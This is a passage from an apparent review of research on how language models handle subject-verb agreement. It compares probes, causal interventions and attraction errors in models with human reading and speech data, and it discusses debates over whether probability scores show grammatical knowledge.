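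They then looked at individual sentences from four hard BLiMP sets, two of which test agreement with an attractor. For each sentence in the agreement sets, they checked whether the probe had found the link between the subject and the verb, and whether the model had chosen the right form. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as unrelated results would. For example, if a probe is right on 60% of sentences and a model on 70%, they match by chance in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases.

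The finding by Agarwal and colleagues is a good reason not to use a probe score in place of an agreement test. But they go too far in arguing that it makes it premature to ask whether models use the probed structure. Every model in the comparison might use that structure and still lose points for other reasons, such as a preference for common verb forms. Differences in those other abilities would then determine the ranking. The finding also doesn't contradict the evidence for circuits that researchers found by changing activations and watching the verb change.

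The choice of what to probe for also matters. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a general difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their probe is the difference between the average activations for the two groups:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical).

After centring the activations, the probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activations point in the direction of θ. This separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in models ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and often worked on kinds of error that the researchers had not used to build the probe. Just before the error, where the two sentences of a pair are still equally grammatical, the probe did no better than one built from shuffled labels. The models' activations therefore reflect an incorrect verb once it has appeared.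 This is evidence of grammatical knowledge, but it does not show how a model predicts the verb.

### Does the circuit find the subject by structure?

Most of these experiments trace the subject's number to the verb. This shows that the number reaches the verb, but not how the model selects "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the noun the verb should agree with. The pairs in Yao and colleagues' study differ only in the subject, so swapping activations can reveal only the paths that carry the subject's number.

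When the researchers changed only what the main head in pythia-1b received from one position, sufficiency was 0.38 for the subject, 0.18 for the preposition and 0.02 for the second noun. This test could not show whether the second noun's grammatical number affects the head, because that noun was the same in both sentences of every pair. The errors on sentences with an attractor suggest that its number does reach the verb by some route. To find that route, a researcher could swap activations between "the key to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets".

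One variation rules out the simplest word-order rule, which is to agree with the first noun. In "at the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office", but the model still agreed with "guard" (the gap was 4.33), and swapping the circuit's activations worked as well as before. The results are still consistent with a slightly better rule, "agree with the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition", which gives the right answer in all of Yao and colleagues' templates, including those with relative clauses. That rule fails inside an object relative clause such as "the farmer that the parents love", where "love" must agree with "parents", but Yao and colleagues did not test the circuit there.

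More direct evidence comes from changing a model's information about sentence structure without changing its information about grammatical number. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "the skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause and must agree with "skater". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, making it treat the gap as part of the clause should shift its choice towards "are", which agrees with "officers".

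The researchers used probes to find eight directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. To keep other information out, they used only past-tense verbs in the training sentences, which mostly hides number, and included the same words both inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "liked the book" is inside a relative clause in "my cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "my cousin liked the book and hated movies". They then pushed the activations at the gap towards "inside" or "outside" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are".

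Changing the middle layers had the effects that the grammar predicts. Errors became more likely when the model was made to treat the gap as inside the clause, and less likely when it was made to treat the gap as outside. In the standard version of BERT, directions from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, so the model seems to have a fairly general category of relative clause. All the layers contained information about clause boundaries, but it affected agreement in this way only in the middle layers, a difference that a probe alone would not have revealed.

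Hao and Linzen report a change of at most 35 percentage points, far less than they later achieved by flipping number itself. The clause boundary may be only one of several cues that BERT uses to choose a noun, or the eight directions may capture only part of how it represents the boundary. BERT also receives the words after the gap, so the result may not apply to left-to-right models.

The experiment on BERT and the syntax unit in the LSTM are better evidence that models use structure than the number circuits, because both concern what determines which noun the verb agrees with. Nobody seems to have combined the two lines of work in a recent left-to-right model. A test could use "the farmer that the parents love swims", in which the model has to carry the number of "parents" to "love" and the number of "farmer" to "swims". If changing the model's representation of the clause boundary made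 the same attention head carry the other noun's number, that would link the way the model moves number information to the structure of the sentence.

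## Comparing a model's errors with people's

Fluent English speakers sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are". Such an attraction error therefore doesn't prove that a speaker lacks the agreement rule, and it may not prove that of a model either. Psychologists have studied these errors for decades and know which sentences often produce them. Researchers can give the same sentences to a language model and check whether it makes errors on the same ones.

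### When people make attraction errors

Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller began this work in 1991 by playing people the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and asking them to repeat it and finish the sentence. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) gives averages from later studies that used simple nouns. Speakers wrongly chose a plural verb after 13% of beginnings like "the key to the cabinets", but made errors after only 3% of those like "the keys to the cabinet".

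People seem to make fewer agreement errors the more deeply an attractor is nested inside the subject. In phrases like "the inscription on the door of the toilets", making the middle noun plural causes more errors than making the last one plural, even though the last one is closer to the verb. A noun in a relative clause, such as "books" in "the editor who rejected the books", also causes fewer errors than one in a prepositional phrase. Nearness to the verb can't fully explain these errors, because speakers make about as many in questions like "are the helicopter for the flights safe?", where the attractor isn't next to the verb, as they do in statements.

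Wagers and colleagues studied reading instead of speech. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and a computer recorded how long they spent on it. Readers normally slow down after a verb with the wrong number. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, on the word after the verb.

| Sentence | Correct verb | Incorrect verb | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was/were … | 313 | 365 | 52 |
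| The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was/were … | 321 | 333 | 12 |
| The driver who the runner waves/wave to … | 337 | 399 | 62 |
| The drivers who the runner waves/wave to … | 331 | 341 | 10 |

A plural attractor removed most of the slowdown in both constructions, as if readers had failed to notice the error. It made no reliable difference when the verb was correct. In another relative-clause experiment that also included plural subjects, a singular attractor had no reliable effect on reading those sentences. So attraction in reading appeared only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong.

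### Two theories of attraction

One theory is that people store the wrong number for the subject phrase. In the best-known version, the plural of "cabinets" spreads upwards from the prepositional phrase to the whole subject, "the key to the cabinets". This explains why deeply nested nouns cause fewer errors, since their number has further to spread. It also explains why singular attractors have little effect, if singular is just the absence of a plural mark. Laurinavichyute calls such theories "faulty encoding accounts" in *Similarity-based Interference and Faulty Encoding Accounts of Sentence Processing* (2021).

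According to the rival theory, cue-based retrieval, people store the subject's number correctly but make errors when they retrieve it. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, so at the verb they have to retrieve the subject from memory. They search for a noun phrase with the features, or cues, that the verb supplies.

| Sentence | Cues | Cues that the subject matches | Cues that the other noun matches |
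|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet are … | subject, plural | subject | none |
| The key to the cabinets are … | subject, plural | subject | plural |
| The key to the cabinets is … | subject, singular | both | none |

In "the key to the cabinets are", "key" matches the subject cue and "cabinets" matches the plural cue, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the error. With "is", "key" matches both cues and "cabinets" matches neither, so there should be no attraction. To avoid predicting attraction in "the keys to the cabinet is", the theory needs the extra assumption that singular is an absence of marking, which would leave no singular cue for "cabinet" to match.

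The reading times support retrieval. If readers stored "the slogan on the posters" as plural with probability p before reaching the verb, an incorrect "were" would seem correct with that probability, which would shorten the average reading time by p × 52 milliseconds. A correct "was" would seem wrong equally often, which would lengthen the average by the same amount. Readers were 32 milliseconds faster with the incorrect verb, so they should have been 32 milliseconds slower with the correct one, but the measured difference was 8 milliseconds and not reliable.

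Agreement errors in relative clauses are also hard to explain by faulty encoding. In "the drivers who the runner wave to", the attractor "drivers" isn't part of the phrase "the runner", so its number can't reach that phrase by moving upwards.

Other experiments had found that plural attractors also slow people down in correct sentences. Wagers and colleagues attribute at least part of this delay to plural nouns taking longer to read, because in their data much of it began before the verb. Readers might also be biased towards accepting sentences as grammatical, which would produce the same asymmetry without retrieval errors.

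### From probabilities to human behaviour

To compare a model with readers, researchers assume that the time people spend on a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal:

reading time = a + b × S(w | c),

where a is a base time and b is the number of milliseconds per bit. Studies of ordinary reading support this relation. Attraction in a model is therefore a fall in the surprisal of an incorrect verb when an attractor is present, the measure that Turk and Neu used to study syncretism.

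For speech errors, *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) uses the incorrect form's share of the two forms' total probability as the model's error rate. Táboas García and Wanner similarly used the correct form's share as a score. People's errors vary from one occasion to the next, so comparing them with a share is fairer than comparing them with a pass or fail result.

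The way surprisal is calculated can by itself make an attractor affect incorrect verbs more than correct ones. Suppose a model gives the correct verb "was" a probability of 0.2 and the incorrect "were" 0.002, and a plural attractor shifts 0.006 from "was" to "were". "Were" becomes four times as probable, so its surprisal falls by 2 bits. "Was" falls only to 0.194, so its surprisal rises by 0.04 bits. A model could show this pattern even if it had stored the wrong grammatical number for the subject, so the argument that favours retrieval in people doesn't apply to surprisal.

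### What recurrent networks share with people

Tal Linzen and Brian Leonard made the first detailed comparison in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They asked 384 people to choose between "is" and "are" after beginnings such as "the demo tape from the popular rock singers". They also trained 20 LSTMs with 50 units and 20 with 1,000 units to predict the verb's number.

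Both people and networks made more errors when there was an attractor, and plural attractors caused more errors than singular ones. People made slightly fewer errors after a relative clause, as in "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers", than after a prepositional phrase. The networks made many more errors after relative clauses, with error rates of 24% for the larger networks and 30% for the smaller ones. After prepositional phrases, the networks made fewer errors than people did. Putting people under time pressure didn't make them behave more like the networks.

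The researchers then tested sentences with two possible attractors, such as "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". People's errors depended only on whether "worms" was singular or plural. The networks made more errors when both nouns were plural than when only "worms" was. Reversing the order of the two nouns, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms", more than doubled the networks' error rate.

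Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks relied partly on a clause's length to detect where it ended. They tested this with "the lion that the tigers ate" and longer versions such as "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". The verb after "ate" must agree with "lion", and the networks made fewer errors on it as the clause got longer. A verb in the position of "ate" must agree with "tigers", and the networks made more errors on it as the clause got longer, even though "tigers" was always the last noun. Both results make sense if the networks were biased toward short relative clauses.

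These networks had learned only to predict grammatical number. Arehalli and Linzen instead used ordinary LSTM language models to simulate six published experiments on people. The results of this larger study support the title of their 2020 paper, *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*. They also tested the smallest version of GPT-2.

| What people do | LSTM | GPT-2 |
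|---|---|---|
| Make more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones | Yes | Yes |
| Make more errors when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase than in a relative clause | No | No |
| Are misled more by "presidents" than by "companies" in "the threat to the presidents of the companies" | Reversed | Yes |
| Tend to match the nearer noun after "the boy or the girls" | Yes, but less | Yes, but less |
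| Use more plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles" than after "the gang near the motorcycles" | No | No |
| Show more attraction after "the waitress who sat near the girls" than after "the waitress who sat the girls" | No | Yes |
| Show attraction inside a relative clause from a noun outside it | Yes | No |
| Show more attraction with incorrect verbs than with correct ones | Yes | No |

The LSTM and GPT-2 each reproduced four of the eight effects, but only two of those were the same. Overall, GPT-2 made far fewer errors than the LSTM, but its pattern of errors was no closer to people's. In the comparison of prepositional phrases and relative clauses, GPT-2's error rates were between 1.2% and 7.7%, people's stayed below 15%, and the LSTMs' often exceeded 50% when there was an attractor.

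The examples with "gang" depend on meaning. "On" suggests that each member has a motorcycle, so people think of several individuals and are more likely to use a plural verb. Arehalli and Linzen suspect that a model trained only on text may not learn to represent the gang as several individuals.

GPT-2's failure on relative clauses is less clear than it looks in the table. The result averages over singular and plural subjects, but people show attraction only with singular ones. When the researchers looked at singular subjects alone, GPT-2 showed attraction too.

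Extra training on grammatical labels didn't help the LSTMs reproduce any further effects, but the choice of text mattered more. LSTMs trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, as people do, but those trained on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* did not. A human-like pattern can depend on a model's training text as well as on how the model works.

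### Attention as a search through memory

Transformers have a mechanism that looks rather like cue-based retrieval. At each word, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and compares it with a list called a key, k, for each available word. The weight on word j is

weight_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ exp(q · k_i),

where q · k_j is large when the query and the key are similar. The query plays the role of the retrieval cues, and the keys play the role of the features of items in memory.

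Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, developed this comparison with GPT-2. People read an incorrect verb faster when another noun matches it in number, and GPT-2's surprisal at the verb correctly predicted this effect. Some attention heads specialise in linking verbs to their subjects, and the weights of these heads were consistent with interference from the other noun. Researchers had to choose the cues for earlier retrieval models by hand, whereas GPT-2 learned its own by predicting the next word.

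Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, object that the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If each head counts as a retrieval, the model makes 144 retrievals at every word, while retrieval theories hold that people make only one or two. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head and trained 15 versions of it on about 100 million words.

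The researchers tested the model on sentences from an experiment in which people judged whether a verb could follow the beginning of a sentence. Some had an agreement attractor, as in "the drawer with the handles really open". Others had a noun that suited the verb's meaning, as in "the drawer with the knife really cuts". People accepted the wrong verb more often in both cases, and more often still when a noun matched the verb in both number and meaning.

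To predict these judgements, Timkey and Linzen measured how much of the attention on the two nouns went to the subject:

relative attention = Attn(subject) / [Attn(subject) + Attn(other noun)].

Relative attention fell with both kinds of attractor, and the two effects added up as they did in people. The sizes matched the human results less well. Without an attractor, people rejected the wrong verb 75% to 90% of the time, but relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56. Meaning also affected relative attention less than number did, while people showed no difference between the two.

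Surprisal from the single-head network fitted the human pattern better, but so did surprisal from GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needs a limited memory to behave like people here. But having one head does make the result easier to interpret. In GPT-2, one specialised head showed interference from number but not meaning, while another showed the reverse, and it is unclear how to combine them.

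A model computes a verb's surprisal from the words before it, but computes the attention weights at the verb only after reading the verb. Those weights therefore can't have caused the surprisal, even when both measures show attraction.

### The distance between the attractor and the verb

*Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) varies the distance between the attractor and the verb while keeping the number of words between the subject and the verb the same. In "the writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs", the attractor "journalists" is next to the verb. In "the writer who knows the journalists the most climbs", two words separate them. The study tested 54 people, a 1.3-billion-parameter replication of GPT-3, and a version of T5 further trained to correct grammar. The main analysis excludes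 20 people who made too many mistakes, leaving 34.

A mismatch between the two nouns reliably affected people's errors only when the attractor was next to the verb. Both models performed close to chance in that position, whereas people mostly overcame the interference. The researchers suggest that people and models are sensitive to how likely one word is to follow another. In "the writers who like the happy young editors cries", the unlikely pair "editors cries" may help people notice the error. When the pair was plausible, as in "the happy young editor cries", T5 accepted the incorrect sentence about half the time.

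The models' scores are imprecise because each combination of features had only five sentences. The researchers kept only sentences that were harder than the median for the GPT-3 replication to predict, which may have made the test harder for that model. They acknowledge that word pairs can't explain attraction in relative clauses like "the drivers who the runner wave to", where the attractor isn't next to the verb.

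### Eleven transformers and two constructions

Both constructions matter for a comparison with people, because a model could show attraction after a prepositional phrase by giving too much weight to the noun nearest the verb. In an object relative clause, the attractor comes before the subject, and the noun nearest the verb is the subject itself. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested both constructions in eleven left-to-right transformers without chat training, from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma families, with between about 120 million and 4 billion parameters.

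They used 24 sets of sentences with prepositional phrases and 48 with relative clauses, all based on sentences from Wagers and colleagues. Each set includes every combination of singular and plural nouns with correct and incorrect verbs. The next table gives the average surprisal, in bits, for the sentences with prepositional phrases.

| Subject and verb | Surprisal without an attractor | Change with an attractor | Effect in people |
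|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan … was | 5.5 | −0.1 | None |
| The slogan … were | 12.7 | −2.4 | Faster reading |
| The slogans … were | 5.6 | 0.0 | None |
| The slogans … was | 11.2 | −0.4 | None, but rarely tested |

All eleven models showed the large drop in the second row, where people show attraction. A fall of 2.4 bits makes the incorrect "were" about five times as probable. Nine models also showed a small drop with plural subjects and incorrect verbs. Von der Malsburg and Padó are reluctant to count this against the models, because two studies of speech found the same effect. The reading experiment they cite for this construction also used only singular subjects, so its results can't be compared directly with the last two rows.

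The match between the models and people is less impressive than it looks. The logarithm in surprisal would produce the lack of an effect on correct verbs anyway. If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, the models' attraction effect is also too small. For singular subjects, a plural attractor reduced the slowdown from the wrong verb in people from 52 to 12 milliseconds, or by about three-quarters. It reduced the wrong verb's extra surprisal in the models from 7.2 to 4.9 bits, or by about a third.

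In relative clauses, the models disagreed with people and with each other.

| Subject and verb, with an attractor | Effect in people | Effect of the attractor on surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The marines who the officer wants … | None | Lower, higher or unchanged, depending on the model |
| The marines who the officer want … | Faster reading | Lower in eight of the eleven models |
| The marine who the officers want … | None | Lower in ten models |
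| The marine who the officers wants … | None | Mixed |

No model reproduced the human pattern, and von der Malsburg and Padó call the results "best described as chaotic". The strangest result is in the third row, where the attractor made the correct verb, "want", more probable in ten models. Its surprisal fell by 0.9 bits on average. An attractor should make the correct verb less probable if it has any effect. The three XGLM models didn't even show the main human effect, in the second row. Across all the models, the attractor lowered the surprisal of incorrect verbs by about 0.9 bits, whether the subject was singular or plural.

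Arehalli and Linzen had already tested GPT-2 on this construction, though von der Malsburg and Padó describe it as untested in transformers. The earlier result was mixed, which fits the new ones. Larger models were no closer to people, and the two Gemma models, including the largest in the study, were among the furthest away. The smaller GPT models came closest. They were trained mainly on English, while the others are multilingual, but monolingual models showed no such advantage on the prepositional phrases.

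Some of the disagreement with people could be too small for a reading experiment to detect. If 7.2 bits correspond to 52 milliseconds, then 0.9 bits correspond to about 7 milliseconds, which is less than the margins of around 15 milliseconds that Wagers and colleagues report for their comparisons of correct sentences. The lack of a human effect in the third row is therefore weak evidence against the models. The models' weak response in the second row is a bigger problem, because people show about as much attraction in relative clauses as after prepositional phrases. The models also disagree with each other, regardless of the human data, so a result from GPT-2 alone can't be generalized to all transformers.

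The researchers conclude that current transformers don't explain how people process agreement. Their evidence supports this well for the models they tested, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters. They suggest that people and transformers may differ because people have to retrieve the subject from memory, while a transformer can attend to the whole context at once. People's trouble with nested clauses would fit the same explanation.

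### Whether human-like errors count in a model's favour

The same score can be good or bad, depending on the purpose of the test. Every attraction error counts against a model if the goal is correct text, but a psychologist would consider a model that never made these errors a poor model of people.

Attraction alone is weak evidence that a model works as people do. Linzen and Leonard call it unsurprising, because a noun that shares the subject's number should, if anything, make the correct verb form more likely. The stronger effect of plural attractors is more specific, but Linzen and Leonard suggest that it could arise because singular nouns are more frequent. Effects that depend on the attractor's position in the sentence's structure are more informative, and models often fail to reproduce them.

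Models might also show attraction because they have copied people's mistakes. Wagers and colleagues found such mistakes in published writing, such as "the problems that incrementality pose". If writers sometimes use the wrong verb after a plural attractor, a perfect predictor of text would give that verb a probability equal to how often they use it, even without human-like memory. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise this possibility and note that it could explain why models from the same family behave alike, but they didn't examine the training text.

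The models' averages show that writers would not need to make many errors for this to work. When a singular subject has a plural attractor, the models typically give "were" about 3% of the probability they assign to "was" and "were" combined, compared with about 0.7% without the attractor. Both figures are well below the 13% error rate in speech experiments.

However, copying can't explain all attraction in neural networks. Linzen and Leonard left out training sentences in which a parser marked the subject and verb as disagreeing. Some errors may have remained where the parser mislabeled the attractor as the subject, but the networks had few wrong verbs to copy. They still showed attraction, and plural attractors had a stronger effect. These networks were LSTMs trained only to predict number. Training a transformer on similarly filtered text would show how much of its attraction comes from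 copying.

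## Deciding what a score says about a model's grammar

Suppose a model prefers "are" to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet" and does equally well on thousands of similar sentences. Getting from this result to the claim that the model has a grammar takes a chain of four statements:

1. The model prefers the correct verb form.
2. It does so in every condition and with many different words.
3. So it represents which noun is the subject.
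4. So it has a grammar.

The first two statements report measurements, and the last two explain them. Some critics don't accept that a preference between two sentences measures grammar. Others accept the scores but suspect that the models use shortcuts. Still others accept that models represent subjects but deny that this amounts to a grammar like a person's.

### Probability and grammaticality

A sentence can be probable without being grammatical. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, gives the example "the key to the cabinets were missing". A sentence can also be grammatical but very unlikely to occur, for example "the lettuce the cabbage saw absconded".

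Katzir argues that people distinguish correctness from probability, in language and elsewhere, while language models only output probabilities. If so, a model's preference for "was" after "the key to the cabinets" might show only that "was" is more common there than "were".

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept the distinction and work out when probabilities can still be informative. They assume that a writer starts with a message m and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability ε. For a grammatical sentence s and a version s′ with one error, this gives approximately

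log P(s) = log P(m)

log P(s′) = log P(m) + log ε + log A,

where A allows for the number of possible errors and for other messages that the writer of s′ might have had in mind. Subtracting one line from the other removes P(m). The difference between the two sentences then depends on the error and not on how common the message is.

Sentences with different messages don't have this advantage. The next table uses invented probabilities in which an error always makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable.

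| Message | Correct sentence | Sentence with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Rare | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

In each row, the correct sentence is much more probable than the incorrect one. But the common message with an error is ten times as probable as the rare message without one, so no cut-off could separate the correct sentences from the incorrect ones. GPT-2 behaves this way with real sentences. It gives "the moon emerge" a higher probability than "the moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

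Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the message. This correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less alike in meaning. Differences in probability within a pair also correlated with differences in people's ratings.

The two English models, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored the correct sentence higher in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen correct one scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. They had predicted that the two groups' scores would overlap, but the gap between 75% and 80% is small, so pairing the sentences seems to have helped less than one might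 expect from the theory.

Agreement pairs also fit one of the assumptions poorly. "The key to the cabinets are missing" is one change away from both "the key to the cabinets is missing" and "the keys to the cabinets are missing". If people write about several keys much more often than about one, the incorrect sentence becomes more probable because it is close to the plural one. Testing singular and plural subjects equally often should reveal this bias, because it also makes the plural sentences easier.

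### Preferring a sentence and rejecting its partner

A model's scores rank any two sentences, even when both are grammatical, as with "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents". A lower score therefore doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical under the model's grammar.

This objection became prominent in an exchange that Steven Piantadosi set off in 2023. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, accepts the whole chain and goes further, treating trained models as genuine theories of language. The argument uses an analogy with physics. A physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared could write

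F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

and find the α that best fits the measurements. Fitting the number amounts to choosing a theory. Training a network, on this view, searches a far larger space of theories in the same way, although the result is much harder to read. On agreement, Piantadosi writes that current models have few apparent problems and cites the 2018 study by Gulordava and colleagues and Goldberg's 2019 test of BERT. Those tests involved LSTMs and a model that sees the words after the verb, so they are thin support for a claim about ChatGPT.

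Katzir replied in 2023 that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Part of the evidence, as Li and Kim recount, was a set of questions on which a chat model chose a likely but ungrammatical continuation over a grammatical one. Hu and colleagues' account suggests why such comparisons are hard to interpret. After "the little duck that met the horses", "destroys" is grammatical but a strange thing to say about a duck, so a model may give it a lower probability than "are", which is ungrammatical but common. The same model may still give "is" a higher probability than "are".

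Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object to the pairs themselves, arguing that applying different standards to people and models overestimates what the models can do. In related work, they treat a model's need for a comparison as itself a difference from people. They therefore leave the chain at its first statement. Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should measure a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. That is a good reason not to rely on prompted judgements, but it doesn't show that models have anything corresponding to a judgement about a single sentence.

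Li and Kim's probes provide some evidence that language models distinguish grammaticality from probability. A probe classifies a single sentence without comparing it to another. To check that their probes weren't just detecting probability, the researchers built some from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability would have learned to give wrong answers on other sentences, but accuracy on those fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

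The models' activations distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that isn't just a difference in probability. Probes succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest, though success required an accuracy only five points above that of a probe with shuffled labels. Some probes also responded to properties such as plausibility, but much less often than to other kinds of grammatical error.

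### Shortcuts and finite tests

Every test has a finite number of sentences, so a model that used some list of shortcuts would pass it. Yao and colleagues' templates, for instance, don't rule out the shortcut "agree with the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition". A researcher can add sentences that defeat one shortcut, but someone can always propose a longer list. Someone who raises this objection accepts that the model scores well across conditions and words, but doesn't accept that it represents subjects.

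Taken strictly, the objection applies to people as well. However many judgements a linguist collects from a speaker, they will fit more than one rule. Linguists credit the speaker with the rule that best explains the judgements, and Katzir gives a formula for this kind of choice. The best hypothesis H about data D is the one that minimises

|H| + |D : H|,

where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D : H| is the length of the data when H is used to describe them. A list of every sentence in the test makes the second term small but the first enormous. Katzir uses the formula against language models, whose training reduces the second term and ignores the first.

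When two explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well, the shorter one is preferable. The rule "the verb agrees with the subject head" stays the same length when a researcher adds relative clauses, invented nouns and nonce sentences, while a list of shortcuts needs new entries. Good scores on varied sentences are therefore evidence for the rule, but a thousand more sentences from the same template add little. However, a network with billions of parameters can store a very long list of shortcuts, so the shortest description of its behaviour may not describe how it works. Changing a model's activations, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with clause boundaries in BERT, is a more direct test of how it works.

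Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, say that today's models don't rely purely on shallow heuristics, though earlier ones often did. They cite two experiments on turning statements into questions. In 2018, recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order, but in 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective and got models that followed sentence structure. The comparison shows that a neural network can learn a structural rule even when its data also fit a simpler one, but not that any particular model has done so for agreement. Small models trained on text without the agreement sentences that distinguish the two rules did not learn the structural one.

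### Mistakes in people and in models

People who say "the key to the cabinets are" still know the agreement rule. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does under limits of memory, time and attention. It seems only fair to treat a model the same way and not conclude from such errors alone that it lacks the rule.

Katzir disagrees, arguing that the distinction between competence and performance is part of the best explanation of human behaviour, but that a model's errors are errors of competence. People often correct themselves when they have time to reread a sentence. On this view, a model has no separate processing limits that could keep it from applying its grammar.

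Several experiments show that a model can hold the right information and still give the wrong answer, so not every agreement error should be called a gap in its knowledge. BERT and the LSTM studied by Lakretz and colleagues could both hold the right number internally and still choose the wrong verb. Writing out their reasoning also helped some models with nested clauses, which resembles a person taking a second look. These results don't show that models have human memory limits.

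Researchers need evidence before they attribute a model's errors to performance rather than to a missing rule. If they attributed every failure to performance, no result could be evidence that the model lacks the rule. Psychologists studying people can cite limits they have measured in other tasks. For a model, a researcher could remove the suspected interference, for example by matching the frequencies of the two verb forms, and check whether the errors disappear. If they don't, the simpler conclusion is that the model lacks the rule for those sentences.

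### How far the recent accounts go

The most sweeping rejection comes from *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary on an article by Futrell and Mahowald, which argues that human language is a computational system that works fundamentally differently from these models. No agreement score could count against that position, because it rejects comparing the models with human language before any testing starts.

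Futrell and Mahowald think that many such objections make a mistake they call the String Statistics Strawman, which is to conclude that a model trained on strings of words can represent only strings. They point out that people learn language from sound, but what they learn isn't limited to patterns of sound. A system that produces probabilities can also have hierarchical structure. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, builds phrases inside phrases and assigns each sentence a probability.

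Whether language models build such structure is then an empirical question, and Futrell and Mahowald answer yes. They rely partly on behavioural tests but more on probes and causal interventions. They concede that a model's internal analysis of a sentence can be wrong and that its representations don't always generalise as a person's would.

They also set a fairly modest standard for having a grammar. They argue that a description can be real and useful even if no single part of the mechanism matches it. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having had the thought, and there may be nothing in their heads that corresponds to that one belief. By this standard, a model has an agreement rule if the rule captures a robust pattern in the model's behavior. Katzir's standard is stricter and requires a system that separates what is correct from what is likely.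 The two sides could therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a model has a grammar.

Futrell and Mahowald report Philip Resnik's objection that the same achievement need not come from the same mechanism. For example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation. Lappin similarly accepts that models match or exceed people on agreement but argues that they process language in a strikingly different way.

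Some of Lappin's evidence comes from ratings of how natural a sentence sounds. After reading an unrelated text, people rate bad sentences a little higher and good ones a little lower. An image has this effect on models but almost none on people, perhaps because people can ignore the image more easily. This is a real difference in processing, but it doesn't involve agreement. The claim that models exceed people on agreement rests mainly on Lampinen's tests of nested clauses, in which the models saw example sentences first.

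A good score also can't show that the model explains human language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), another reply to Piantadosi, argues that a scientific theory must offer interpretable explanations and not just predictions. Futrell and Mahowald agree that models don't replace linguistic theories. Even if a trained network contains an agreement rule, someone still has to find and state it.

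### What the evidence covers

Even a reliable result about agreement covers a small part of grammar. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025, which reported 1,015 results. English was the only language studied in 69% of the articles and was included in 91%. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. Researchers concentrated on things that are easy to test, such as agreement and parts of speech, and 62% of the articles covered only one kind of phenomenon.

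Graichen and colleagues planned to summarise what all these studies show about syntax, but definitions and methods varied too much, so they used results from BLiMP instead. The median score was above 85% for each kind of agreement and below 75% for most phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to or where "ever" can occur. Agreement is thus one of the easier parts of grammar for these models. Inferring a general command of grammar from high agreement scores is what Leivada, Dentella and Günther call an unlicensed generalisation in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024). Success on one task may indicate a broad ability in people without indicating the same ability in a model.

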